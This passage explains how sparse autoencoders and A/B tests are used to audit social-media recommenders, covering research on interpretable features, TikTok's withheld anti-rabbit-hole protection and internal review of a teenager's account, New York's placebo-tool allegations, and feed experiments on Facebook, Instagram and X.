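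For automated decisions in general, Gryz and Rojszczak favour certification, with statistical checks that a system's decisions are reliable. They concede that this still wouldn't tell people why they got one result and not another, and they don't conclude that explanations are pointless. Someone can sue over a plane crash without knowing how a processor works, because a court can appoint experts who do.

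### How a sparse autoencoder works

An expert would want something shorter than 16,000 branchings and more faithful than a caption. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that engineers train on the embeddings or other internal numbers of a finished recommender. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, use a common version. It takes an embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers, subtracts a learned offset $b$, and measures how well the result matches each of $N$ learned patterns:

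$$z = W_{\text{enc}}^{T}(x - b)$$

The list $z$ is much longer than $x$. In their experiments $d$ is 64 and $N$ is between 2,048 and 8,192. The next step keeps the $K$ largest values in $z$ and sets the rest to zero, with $K$ between 36 and 56. The last step tries to rebuild the embedding from what is left:

$$a = \text{TopK}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the embedding space, so $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of at most $K$ directions. Each of the $N$ positions is a feature, and its value in $a$ is its activation. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimise

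$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \gamma\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second trains "dead" features, which never activate, to predict what the active features left out.

In a toy example, each embedding has two numbers, there is no offset, and the three feature directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. For $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, the matches are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $K = 1$, only the third feature is kept, and it rebuilds $2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$ exactly, so one feature at strength 2 accounts for both numbers. For $x = (2, 0.5)$, the matches are 2, 0.5 and 1.6. Only the first feature is kept, and it rebuilds $(2, 0)$, so the 0.5 is lost.

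Some researchers add a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j h_j$, to the loss instead of fixing $K$. Here $h_j \ge 0$ is the activation of feature $j$, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active.

Neither loss mentions meaning, so it isn't obvious that the features should match anything a person would recognise. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, offer a reason to expect it. Suppose that each of a customer's purchases comes from one of many behavioural modes, such as "dog lover" or "new parent", and that the customer's embedding is the average of the embeddings of the things they bought. Someone who shops as a dog lover 70% of the time and as a new parent 30% of the time then has, on average, the embedding

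$$u \approx 0.7\, d_{\text{dog}} + 0.3\, d_{\text{parent}}$$

where each $d$ is the typical embedding of purchases in that mode. This is the form that a sparse autoencoder looks for: a few directions, each with a weight. The derivation works for averages. For deep networks, Kozaczuk and colleagues, who work at Amazon, treat it as a plausibility argument that needs testing.

### Genres and film tags

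In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025), Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, mostly from the AI laboratory of the Russian bank Sber, trained small transformers to predict the next film or song in a person's history. They trained the main model on MovieLens-20M, a public collection of film ratings, without giving it titles or genres. It had three layers and represented each step in a history with 64 numbers. They then trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of the first layer.

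To name the features, they measured how closely each one's activation followed each genre label, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The best feature for horror scored 0.71 and the best for science fiction 0.64, but the best for drama scored only 0.32 and the best for crime 0.29. Across all genres, the best features averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the original 64 numbers. Other features matched things missing from the genre list, such as Japanese anime, *Star Wars* and films from the 1980s.

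The model contained traces of recognisable categories, and the autoencoder made them easier to find. But the names given to the features are approximate. The "crime" feature was active only 34% of the times a crime film appeared, so an engineer who used it to count crime films would miss about two thirds of them.

The team also measured what the rewriting cost, by replacing the layer's real output with the rebuilt one. They report nDCG, an accuracy score that is higher when the film a person actually chose next appears nearer the top of the list:

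| Penalty $\lambda$ | Features active on average | Variation explained | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 96% | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 85% | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 68% | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 34% | 0.058 |

Klenitskiy and colleagues chose the first setting, which matched genres best and reduced accuracy by about 2%. But it uses about 102 active features to describe 64 numbers, so the description is longer than the original, although each feature may be easier to name. With nine active features, which a person could take in at a glance, accuracy falls by 13%.

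A feature's name is a guess until someone tests it by changing the feature and observing the effect, which researchers call steering. The team set one feature's activation to a chosen value, rebuilt the layer and ran the rest of the network. For a user whose recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers, setting the science-fiction feature to 2 added several science-fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them, though many were also action films or thrillers. For another user, whose list was all science fiction, setting the feature to −2 removed every science-fiction film. Across all test users, the share of recommendations in each of the five genres tested rose steadily as the team increased that genre's feature.

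This is much better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the feature affects the output. Changes of less than 2 in either direction usually lowered accuracy by less than 10%, while changes above 5 could lower it a great deal. Nearly all values in the real data are below 5, so the model's response to a value of 5 is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users.

The same team compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to find a genre in the model's internal numbers. The probe matched the genres much better, averaging 0.7, and steered the model about as well. An assessor who already knows what to look for, such as dieting videos, may therefore do better with a probe. But an autoencoder can find categories that nobody thought to label.

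Spišák and colleagues, two of whom work at the recommendation company Recombee, studied models that compress a person's whole history into one embedding and expand it into scores for every item. On MovieLens-25M, a linear model called ELSA with 1,024-number embeddings kept 87% of its nDCG when the autoencoder used only 8 active features, and 94% when it used 32. Changing the loss to compare the angles of the original and rebuilt embeddings raised the 94% to 97%.

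They named features using tags that MovieLens users had attached to films. They ran each film through the model as if it were a user's entire history, recorded which features activated, and matched those features with the film's tags. "Quentin Tarantino" and "James Bond" were among the tags with the most distinctive patterns. One feature was the best match for "Ralph Fiennes", "Anthony Hopkins", "Edward Norton", "FBI" and "Hannibal Lecter", which is understandable because all five tags are associated with films about Lecter.

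To steer, Spišák and colleagues scaled a user's activations to add up to 1 and mixed in the chosen feature $j$:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{z} + \alpha\, e_j$$

Here $\bar z$ holds the scaled activations, and $e_j$ is 1 for feature $j$ and 0 elsewhere. For one fan of classic Hollywood films, setting $\alpha$ to 0.15 on the "love story" feature added *Titanic* to the recommendations, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the user's existing taste.

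Steering a second type of model, MultVAE, by the feature that best represented a tag failed completely because many tags shared the same feature. Choosing the feature most unique to each tag helped, but the results were still worse than ELSA's. Yet by one of the team's measures, MultVAE's features were the most selective. An assessor who judged the features only by how well they matched tags would have preferred the model that was hardest to steer. Spišák and colleagues advise some caution about which recommenders suit this method.

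### Popularity and women's fashion

Many recommenders favour items that are already popular, which leaves less room for niche ones. Ahmadov and Mansoury, of Delft University of Technology, looked for features behind this tendency in SASRec, a small transformer with two layers and 64 numbers per embedding. They invented users who had chosen only from the most popular 10% of items and others who had chosen only from the least popular 10%. For each feature $j$ they then computed the difference between its average activations in the two groups, divided by a typical spread:

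$$d_j = \frac{\mu_{j,\text{pop}} - \mu_{j,\text{unpop}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{j,\text{pop}}^2 + \sigma_{j,\text{unpop}}^2)/2}}$$

A large positive $d_j$ means that the feature is associated with popular items. Ahmadov and Mansoury's method, PopSteer, turns these features down and turns up features with a large negative $d_j$. They deliberately exaggerated the invented users' behavior to separate popularity from other influences, and they acknowledge that nobody behaves this way. On real histories, the feature most strongly linked to popularity was most active for people who mainly chose popular items.

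*Opening the Black Box* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025), a shorter version of the work, reports a test on a million film ratings. Adjusting all 4,096 features raised the share of recommendations that went to unpopular films from 49% to 62% and lowered nDCG from 0.1166 to 0.1106, or about 5%. Adding random noise to the features lowered accuracy by nearly as much but raised the share only to 55%. The direction of PopSteer's adjustments therefore mattered. Adjusting only the 1,024 features most strongly linked to popularity raised the share to just 51%. In this model, at least, no small group of features seems to account for most of the popularity bias.

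The 2026 version adds a stricter control, which applies the same adjustments to randomly chosen features. On the film data, at the middle of three settings, 57% of items appeared in at least five people's recommendations with PopSteer, against 48% with random features. On restaurant data from Yelp the gap was much smaller, and in one setting random features did slightly better, at 34.5% against 34.1%. Ahmadov and Mansoury describe PopSteer's advantage as consistent across all datasets, which slightly overstates their results.

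Alfasi and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University, studied an older kind of recommender, which multiplies a user's embedding by an item's to get a score. They trained it on Amazon's fashion data with only 20 numbers per embedding. Their autoencoder had 50 features and was a "Matryoshka" version, named after the Russian nesting dolls, which must rebuild the embedding from the first 5 features alone, then from the first 10, and so on. This is meant to make the early features capture broad categories and the later ones finer distinctions.

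A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labeled each feature based on the 25 products that activated it most. Six features got labels related to women's products. Multiplying their activations by 1.5 raised the share of women's items in people's recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. Each list had fifty items, so each change was about half an item per person. Larger multipliers gradually raised the share further. The direction of these changes fits the labels, but the test had fifty users and did not compare these features with randomly chosen ones, so it is weak support for what Alfasi and colleagues call a controllable axis.

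### A test with known answers

With real data, nobody knows exactly which features a sparse autoencoder should find. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore defined 75 modes of shopping and had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 imaginary customers, each a mixture of two to six modes. They averaged the embeddings of the products in each history and compressed the result to between 16 and 128 numbers. Sparse autoencoders recovered most of the 75 modes at every level of compression and outperformed simpler methods.

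Recent studies have raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. Cui and others (2026) found that they can miss features known to be in a language model. According to Kozaczuk and colleagues, Korznikov and others (2026) showed that autoencoders with frozen random directions can match fully trained ones on language models. If random directions do as well as learned ones, plausible labels may reflect the labeller's skill at finding patterns more than what is in the model. Kozaczuk and colleagues ran the random comparison on their imaginary customers and found that training helped, as long as the autoencoder had only moderately more features than the embedding had numbers.

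The team built the customers as mixtures of modes, so their result shows that the method can find modes if embeddings have that form. To investigate whether a real recommender's embeddings do, they used the feature names to search two public datasets for groups of users matching a written description. The searches did at least as well as simpler methods, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that real embeddings are mixtures of modes.

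### From a named feature to a safety claim

Suppose an assessor finds a feature in a short-video service's ranker that activates on extreme dieting videos. This isn't yet evidence of harm, because a system that limits such videos for teenagers needs to represent them just as much as one that promotes them. The assessor can use steering to test whether raising the feature brings more dieting videos into the feed, but this test can't determine how many are too many.

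The trials over teenagers' use of Instagram left open whether its ranker has learned to detect lonely teenagers, and these methods suggest a way to find out. Ahmadov and Mansoury could invent users who like popular items because popularity is easy to define. Nobody knows what a lonely teenager's history looks like, so an assessor would have to survey real teenagers, match their answers to their accounts, and compare activations between the lonely ones and the rest. A feature that differed might track late-night use rather than loneliness. If no feature differed, the ranker might still detect loneliness in a way the autoencoder missed. A feature that helped an auditor find lonely teenagers would also help an advertiser find them, and Kozaczuk and colleagues developed their method partly to find audiences from a written description.

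Information that the autoencoder fails to rebuild can also matter. Klenitskiy and colleagues note that perfect reconstruction isn't the goal, since an autoencoder that keeps everything may be no easier to interpret. That is reasonable for research, but the missing 4% of variation leaves a gap for an assessor, because a small average loss can be a large one for a small group of users. One remedy is to leave the autoencoder in place, as in the design of Spišák and colleagues, so that the service computes every score from the rebuilt embedding. Nothing in the original embedding could then bypass the features. The recommendations would be less accurate, however, and the assessor would still have to interpret the features correctly.

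The names given to an autoencoder's features depend on who or what supplies them. Klenitskiy and colleagues could find genres because the data came with genre labels. Alfasi and colleagues instructed their language model to return "no clear concept" only if it could find no stable broad theme, and to add a more specific subtype whenever a label resembled an earlier one. Some of the variety in the labels may therefore come from the instructions. Labels for how a video affects people are scarcer than labels for what it contains, though MovieLens users do attach some. One of these tags, "boring", had the least distinctive pattern of all the tags in two of the three setups that Spišák and colleagues tested. Viewers' reactions may be harder to find in an embedding than directors or genres, but a single tag is weak evidence for this.

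After a recommender is retrained, the names given to its features may no longer fit. Klenitskiy and colleagues noticed that the features' average match with genres varied between training runs, so they averaged five runs. A service that updates its ranker daily would have to find and name the features again, or show that the old names still fit. Repeating this often looks feasible for a small model, since PopSteer's autoencoder took less than 45 minutes to train on each dataset and left the recommender unchanged. Automatic steering tests could then check each new set of names, much as companies already test new versions for engagement.

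All of these experiments used public or synthetic data, and none examined a recommender in live use. The film version of ELSA has about 41,000 items with 1,024 numbers each, or 42 million parameters. Pinterest's PinFM has nearly 500 times as many in its embedding tables alone. At that scale, checking the names given to features could be the harder problem, because a large service's features may concern subjects that no public tag list covers. Computing power may be less of an obstacle, since researchers have already trained sparse autoencoders on the largest language models, and the computation needed depends more on the length of each embedding than on the number of items. The small demonstration model that X released in May would be a convenient intermediate step, though its features might differ from those of X's production model.

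An embedding is also only one part of the system. If retrieval never fetches a video, changing a feature in the ranker can't bring it into the feed. Facebook's error with the angry reaction was in a weight that people had set by hand, so an autoencoder trained on the ranking network would not have revealed it.

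## TikTok's internal review of one teenager's account

Unlike a network's features, a service's logs record what the whole system showed a person. In March 2023, TikTok's safety and algorithm teams used such logs to review the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, who had died by suicide in February 2022. Bloomberg had asked the company why the account was still receiving videos about suicide a year after his death, according to the Slovenian news report *Razkrili dokumente*.

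TikTok marked the resulting 14-page document "privileged and confidential" and shared it with ten of its teams, according to Takvim's *TikTok’un gizli deneyi ortaya çıktı! 15 milyon kullanıcı etkilendi*. The company later handed it over in litigation, and it remains under court seal. Bloomberg Businessweek reported its contents on 4 August 2026, and most of what the public knows about it comes from that reporting.

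### What the logs established

The teams examined the 7,563 videos the account received in the last two weeks of Nasca's life, an average of 540 a day. They found 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggles and about 10% broke TikTok's rules on normalising suicide or self-harm, according to Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*. Takvim listed survivors' stories, suicide awareness, mental health problems and sadness after a breakup among the themes in the larger group.

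The records also showed that on 25 January 2022 TikTok had randomly placed the account in a control group. The company had begun changing its recommender in 2021 to break up runs of potentially harmful videos. In early 2022 it switched on this protection for 90% of American users and withheld it from the other 10%, about 15 million people. The reviewers wrote that the protection "did not take effect on this user by design" (quoted in Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*).

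Staff could look up the number of videos and the date of the assignment, but they had to judge each video to calculate the two percentages. Reviewers with a narrower idea of sadness would have counted fewer than 73%. The teams concluded that the account "fell into a filter bubble" (quoted in Tubefilter, 2026). "Filter bubble" is TikTok's term for a rabbit hole.

Being in the control group doesn't fully explain why the account received roughly 750 rule-breaking videos in two weeks. Grover and Wang, two TikTok executives, list removing such videos and limiting repetitive topics as separate measures, and nobody has reported that TikTok stopped removing them for the control group. Moderators and automatic detection presumably missed these videos. If so, users with the limit on repetitive topics could have received them too, though perhaps fewer each.

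### Why a filter for single videos was not enough

*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the 73% as videos that did not break TikTok's rules, so they seem to be separate from the videos that did. If so, a filter that removed every violating video would have left all of the 73%, or about 5,521 videos. Even if every violating video fell within the 73%, the filter would have left 63% of the total, or about 4,765 videos on those themes in two weeks, which is 340 a day.

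These figures are also calculated as if nothing replaced the videos that the filter removed. In practice the service would have filled the gaps with the next candidates, and a ranker that had learned to predict interest in sad videos would probably have picked more of them.

TikTok could cover most of the 73% with stricter rules, but those rules would have to ban people from talking about a breakup or about surviving a crisis. *Razkrili dokumente* reports that researchers have found that exposure to suicidal behaviour can increase the risk for some vulnerable people, while stories of people who found help in a crisis can have a protective effect. A systematic review of research on social media found evidence of both effects. A ban on the whole subject would therefore also remove the stories that can protect people.

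A filter based only on a video's content must also treat the first breakup video someone sees the same way as the three hundredth. To treat them differently, the system has to track what the account has already been shown. TikTok recognised this before Nasca's account entered the experiment. In December 2021, it described content that "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters", as quoted by Tom's Guide.

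### How dispersion was meant to work

TikTok's remedy, called dispersion, places other videos between similar ones. In the same announcement, TikTok (2021) gave the example of an existing rule against recommending two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound. The company was testing ways to avoid a series of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. It was also trying to detect when a person was watching mostly a narrow range of permitted content, such as videos about loneliness.

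The second aim is harder to meet than the first. If TikTok applied its rule for creators to sad videos, every other video in the feed could still be sad, or 3,782 of the 7,563. To limit the overall share of sad videos, a system needs to check further back in the feed.

A filter after the ranking stage can limit how many videos an account is shown on one subject, such as dieting, by counting them. Once the account reaches the limit, the system skips further videos on that subject, however high their scores, and takes the best candidate on another subject. TikTok's introduction to its recommender says that the company applies additional rules at different points in the process. Such a rule can leave the ranking network unchanged, so the network may still predict strong interest in the videos that the rule holds back.

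A hypothetical limit of two sad videos in any ten consecutive ones would have allowed the account at most 1,514 such videos in the two weeks, instead of the about 5,521 it received. That is still 108 a day, because the account received so many videos in total. If the number of sad videos matters as well as their share, the rule also needs a daily limit.

The rule also depends on the model that labels videos by subject. Let 73% of the candidates be sad, and let that model recognise 70% of those and never mislabel anything else. Of every 1,000 candidates, 511 then have the label, 219 are sad without having it, and 270 are about something else. The rule holds labelled videos to 20% of the feed. If the system fills the other 80% from the remaining 489 candidates in proportion, unlabelled sad videos take up

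$$0.80 \times \frac{219}{489} \approx 36\%$$

of the feed. The total is about 56% instead of the intended 20%. An engineer who checked the rule with the same labels would find that it worked perfectly. The European Commission takes the view that TikTok's dispersion is ineffective, and missed labels are one way in which such a rule could fail.

### What the staff could only suggest

The reviewers also looked for what had started the run of videos. Nasca had mostly searched for sport and comedy, but also for songs about loneliness and hopelessness by popular musicians. According to Takvim, the reviewers thought these searches may have influenced the recommendations, while *Razkrili dokumente* reports that they thought the searches probably had.

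The guess is reasonable, but the staff couldn't confirm it from the logs, because searches are one signal among many. In principle, they could have tried a perturbation test, running the recommender again without the searches. But by March 2023 they would have needed the models and the stock of videos from more than a year earlier. The test would also have covered only the first few recommendations, because a different feed would then have led to different reactions, which aren't in the logs.

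A simple model of the feedback loop suggests how little a single signal may matter. Let $s_t$ be the share of sad videos in one batch of recommendations. Suppose the user finishes 60% of the sad videos and 40% of the others, and the next batch matches the mix of finished videos. Then

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{0.6}{0.4}\cdot\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

so the odds of a sad video grow by half with each batch. Starting from 5%, the share reaches 75% after ten batches. Starting from 1%, it takes fourteen. If a search had raised the starting share from 1% to 5%, it would have brought the same feed forward by four batches without changing where it ended up. A real recommender is far more complicated, and these numbers are invented, but a log of the later videos would look much the same either way.

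One account's log also can't show what the protection would have done for that account, because it records only the feed that Nasca received. TikTok could estimate the odds by comparing the experiment's two groups. If 30 in every 10,000 accounts without the protection fell into a filter bubble, against 10 in every 10,000 with it, then the protection would have prevented at least two thirds of the cases in the control group. An account picked at random from those cases would have had at least a two in three chance of staying out of a filter bubble with the protection on.

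TikTok has not published such a comparison. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for the experiment's full results, including any differences between the groups, in a letter released by Blackburn's office (2026). *Razkrili dokumente* reports that a lawyer for TikTok replied that the company could not hand over the review or answer in detail during litigation.

Even a clear result would show which videos people received, not why someone died. Suicide has complex causes, and nobody can prove from one person's activity on a social network that particular videos caused it. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* also notes that the findings alone do not establish that TikTok caused Nasca's death. TikTok has told Congress that it does not believe its platform has caused users' suicides.

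### Why TikTok kept a control group

Withholding a change from some users helps a company measure the change's effect. Suppose TikTok had given the protection to everyone in January and found in March that people were receiving fewer sad videos. The protection might have been responsible, but so might the end of winter or a new moderation policy. A randomly chosen group without the protection would experience the same season and policy, so engineers could more confidently attribute a difference between the groups to the protection, though such tests have limits. Stanciuc calls this kind of test, which TikTok called a "backtest", a standard technique, and the senators accept in their letter that testing for effectiveness is common practice.

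The dispute is more about what TikTok measured and whom it included. The reviewers described the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", meaning daily active users, and other core metrics. According to Takvim, TikTok has called the experiment a routine test of whether the safety changes worked as intended. The experiment could have measured both safety and usage, but the two call for different lengths of time. With 15 million people in the smaller group, a substantial fall in repetitive videos should have been visible within weeks at most. Some users stayed in the control group for six months or a year, which fits better with measuring small, slow changes in how often people return.

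Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* also calls the split between the groups unusual. Google, for instance, first tries new features on a small group. A company that gives a change to 90% of users probably already expects it to work, and withholds it from the rest to confirm that. In TikTok's defense, the blog says that engagement was only one consideration and that people with the protection probably saw depressive videos too.

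Confirmation did not need 15 million people. Suppose TikTok had 150 million American users and half of them opened the app on a given day. The margin of error for the difference between a control group of $n_1$ people and a protected group of $n_2$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

This comes to about 0.03 percentage points with 10% of users in the control group, and still only 0.08 with 1%. The larger group helped TikTok detect very small changes in daily use, but it also left 13.5 million more people without the protection.

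TikTok's reviewers recommended reducing the control group to less than 1% of users and the time each person spent in it to seven days. According to Takvim, an update to the document warned that cutting the group to a tenth of its size would still leave at least 1.8 million Americans unprotected and at risk of entering filter bubbles. (This is more than a tenth of 15 million, presumably because TikTok had gained users.)

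The recommended smaller group would reduce the number of people without the protection at any one time. The recommended seven-day limit would spread the risk across more people if TikTok kept running the test, since a new group of 1.8 million each week would mean about 94 million placements in a year. This rotation would not reduce harm caused by single videos. It would help only if long runs are worse than short ones, which was TikTok's reason for building the protection. The limit would also prevent the test from showing what happens to people who go without the protection for months.

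The experiment also makes the feed harder to certify, because a certificate covers one version and TikTok was running two. An assessor who opened a single American test account in early 2022 would have had a 90% chance of getting the protected version, and could then have reported, accurately for that account, that the protection was on. To find out about the 15 million people without it, the assessor would have needed the company's list of current experiments.

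### New York's allegations about the reset tool

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024, accusing it of designing an addictive platform and misleading families about its safety. On 7 October 2026 a court unsealed her amended complaint, which covers the withheld protection and adds claims about Algo Refresh, a tool TikTok introduced in March 2023 for users who want to reset their recommendations. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

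According to the complaint, TikTok gave some people who tried to use the tool a version that appeared to work but left their recommendations unchanged. Biometric Update describes three such experiments in 2023, with more than 19,000 users before the launch, more than 28,000 in April and more than 16,000 in May. These add up to over 63,000 placements, though some people may have been counted more than once. The users allegedly included children and teenagers. The complaint alleges that TikTok compared them with users of the working tool to see how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue.

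A product manager for digital well-being objected that the tool was meant to give people transparency and control. "A placebo group completely conflicts with that," the manager wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*. Another employee defended the method as common in product testing.

The technical argument for a dummy button is that it creates two similar groups of users who all wanted a reset. Comparing people who ask for a reset with people who don't would give a misleading estimate of what the reset does, because many of those who ask are unhappy with their feed. Drug trials use placebos for much the same reason, but patients in those trials normally know that they may get one. TikTok could have told users that it was testing the tool, or compared two working resets that lasted for different lengths of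 time.

New York also alleges that the working version reset recommendations for only 200 videos, after which TikTok again drew on the user's earlier history. At the rate Nasca's account received videos, 200 would last less than half a day. TikTok says the allegations mischaracterise how Algo Refresh works, and that like most companies it regularly tests new products and features to see how they perform in the real world.

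TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims. In a court filing, it confirmed that part of its traffic continued to receive "the original experience" in some tests, but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users (Carville and Mekelburg, *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features*). James argues that the company made their experience "less safe by design". The two sides disagree partly about what to compare these users' experience with. People in the control group kept the feed that everyone had before the change, so they were no worse off than before. But if the protection worked, they were less safe than the other 90%. TikTok could argue that the protection made no difference, but that would be awkward because the company cites such protections as evidence of its commitment to safety.

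## Experiments on the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X

TikTok's control group was part of an A/B test. Pinterest, Tencent and Kuaishou also use A/B tests to check new models, mainly for their effect on engagement or revenue. Academic researchers have also run randomised experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, to find out whether a feed changes what people feel and believe.

### How an A/B test works

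Nobody can calculate from a network's parameters how a new version will affect its users. An A/B test avoids this problem by comparing what happens to two groups of users, without examining how the recommender works internally.

Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome for user $i$ under the new version, for instance minutes spent in the app, and let $Y_i(0)$ be the outcome for the same user under the old one. Engineers can observe only one of these for any user. But if chance decides who gets which version, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody recorded. The difference between the group averages,

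$$\hat\tau = \bar Y_{\text{new}} - \bar Y_{\text{old}}$$

therefore estimates the average of $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$ across all users.

This calculation uses no information about the inside of the model, so the method works as well on a network with a trillion parameters as on a change of button colour. For the same reason, engineers can know that a new ranker raised viewing time by 0.3% without knowing how it did so. If the new version combines three changes, the test measures only their net effect.

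The average can also hide what happened to individuals. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 100 in each report feeling lonely at the end. The new version may have affected nobody's loneliness, or it may have made 50 people lonely and relieved 50 others. The data would look the same in either case, because nobody used both versions over the same weeks.

Small effects need large groups, because two random groups always differ a little by luck. By a standard rule of thumb, the smallest effect that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is

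$$\delta \approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies from person to person.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the feeds of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave some consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, and left others on the default ranked feed. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the sample was 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

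People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The changes were mixed, so whether the chronological feed was safer depends on which of them matter more.

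Despite all this, the team found no detectable effect on political attitudes or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party). This null result is more informative than most because the sample was so large. If the 23,000 Facebook users had been split into two equal groups, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.04 standard deviations by the rule of thumb. Unequal groups and dropout would raise that threshold somewhat, but a large average effect over those three months is unlikely.

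However, the result depends on what the ranked feed is compared with, and a chronological feed is an odd alternative. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that the pool of posts Facebook draws on makes sense only with ranking. Without it, a user's feed would fill with posts from every group they had joined and from people who post all day. Engineers choosing between two rankers would learn little from comparing either one with a chronological feed.

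An outside team could not have run the experiment alone. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the same project, describes how the work was divided. Meta and the research organisation NORC collected the data, and Meta wrote the code to prepare it, which the academics reviewed. The lead academics registered the analysis plan in advance and had the final say on both the plan and the paper's text.

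### The dispute over what the ranked feed was

Facebook changed its ranking while the experiment was running. According to *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. The 2023 paper did not report these changes. The people in its control group therefore used an emergency version of the feed for part of the study.

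To estimate the effect of the temporary changes, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counts views of news links. They classified more than a thousand outlets using published ratings of factual accuracy. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

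The result can be roughly corrected for the emergency changes. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59.1. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1/0.76). They probably covered only about 51 of the 91 days, which would make it about 68. The ordinary ranking would therefore still have shown between 22% and 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, so the criticism seems to shrink the finding rather than reverse it. This correction is only indicative, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues say that a surge of election misinformation could also have affected their estimate.

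The original team replied that it had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that readers shouldn't apply the results to other periods. It stood by its conclusions and pointed out that it had already warned in the 2023 paper that a different ranking might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports both replies and a comment from Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer. He said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

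Both groups lived through the same election in the same weeks, so the randomised comparison gives a sound estimate for that autumn. But readers naturally took "Facebook's algorithm" to mean the one Facebook normally runs, and the estimate may not apply to that one. Preregistration commits researchers to a design but does not commit the platform to keeping its ranking unchanged. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could therefore improve its feed while it knows that researchers are watching. They offer no evidence that Meta did this, and the election was reason enough for emergency measures. An assessor who announces a test in advance faces the same problem, because the company could improve its system for the duration of the test.

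### What people engage with and what they say they want

X is easier to study without the company's help, because its website lets people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and outsiders can collect the posts in each. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two feeds in February 2023, when the service was still called Twitter. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. They also used Twitter's API, its interface for outside software, to request the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants then judged the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each had come from.

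Every participant judged both feeds, unlike in a usual A/B test, so differences between people do not affect the comparison. However, the experiment measures reactions to single tweets, not the effect of using a feed for weeks.

Tweets from the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the other party. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. People also felt 0.17 SD worse about the other party after reading tweets from the ranked feed. As a check, the team had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were similar.

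Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they were shown. They slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service. These findings can both be true, as Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model suggests.

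Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies choose between rankers partly by whether users come back. The feed did make people happier, but it also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's tests had therefore not screened out tweets that made people angry.

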